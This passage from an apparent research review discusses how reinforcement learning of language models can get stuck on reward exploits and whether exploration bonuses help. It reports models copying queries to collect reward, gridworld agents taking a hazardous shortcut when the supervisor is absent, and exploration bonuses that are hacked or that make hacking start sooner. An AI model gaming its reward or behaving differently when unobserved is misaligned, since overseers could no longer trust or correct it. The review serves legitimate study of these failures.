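If training settles on a lower peak because the policy never tries anything better, a policy that tries more should do better under the same reward. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first demonstrated this with simulated robots in a maze they designed. Robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal, measured in a straight line, so a search guided by the score got stuck in dead ends near the goal. Novelty search, which ignored the score and favoured robots that finished in new places, solved the maze far more reliably. Reaching the goal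 earned the highest possible score, so the dead ends are a clear example of case C. However, the method was evolutionary, so it bred variations of small networks instead of following a gradient.

*SAGE* (2025) reports a similar trap for a language model that rewrites search queries. Modern search systems often do well with the original query, so the model earned high reward by copying it and stopped looking for better versions. The remedy prompted the model to try alternatives and penalised copying. Because the penalty lowers the reward for the proxy, an improvement cannot be attributed to wider exploration alone.

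Çağatan and Zhao tried to widen the search in their gridworlds without changing the task reward. With one prompt, they asked the model to consider unexplored regions and to question whether the obvious move was best. In the supervisor world, the model explored more at first, then found the short path through the hazard and settled on it as before. Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 made no difference either. These results suggest that the reward is at fault, because the short path earns more when the supervisor is absent.

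Çağatan and Zhao also added an entropy bonus to the choice of each word. At a strength of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits, and at 0.1, they produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that a model must commit to a better route for many steps to find it, whereas the bonus only varies individual choices. For example, a model that departs from its usual move 5% of the time, independently at each step, will make ten departures in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts.

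Telling a model the goal can be more effective. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its observed reward rose from −19.9 to 6.8 and its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. The model was therefore capable of behavior that earned much more observed reward, but it had rarely tried that behavior unprompted. This supports the geometric explanation's claim about starting probability, although the test involved no training.

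The evidence on exploration bonuses for language models is less clear. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a model that searches documents to answer questions. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and, in one version, an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities, but a hardware conflict had stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps. Before training, the model also already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, which left the bonus little to add.

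Some exploration bonuses may not widen the search. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses can push a policy back towards its reference, and so favour outputs that were already likely, when they include a penalty for moving away from it. If a bonus fails to help, that is therefore not good evidence that the policy had already explored enough.

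Exploration bonuses can also be hacked. *CDE* (2025) rewards outputs to which the model assigns low probability, but caps this bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because a model could otherwise earn it with strange, low-quality answers. If failed outputs get zero reward, they also get no bonus, so the bonus can reinforce only rare outputs that pass the checker, whether they are correct solutions or exploits. In the *SimHack* experiments, sampling more outputs per prompt, a simpler way to widen the search, could also make hacking start earlier.
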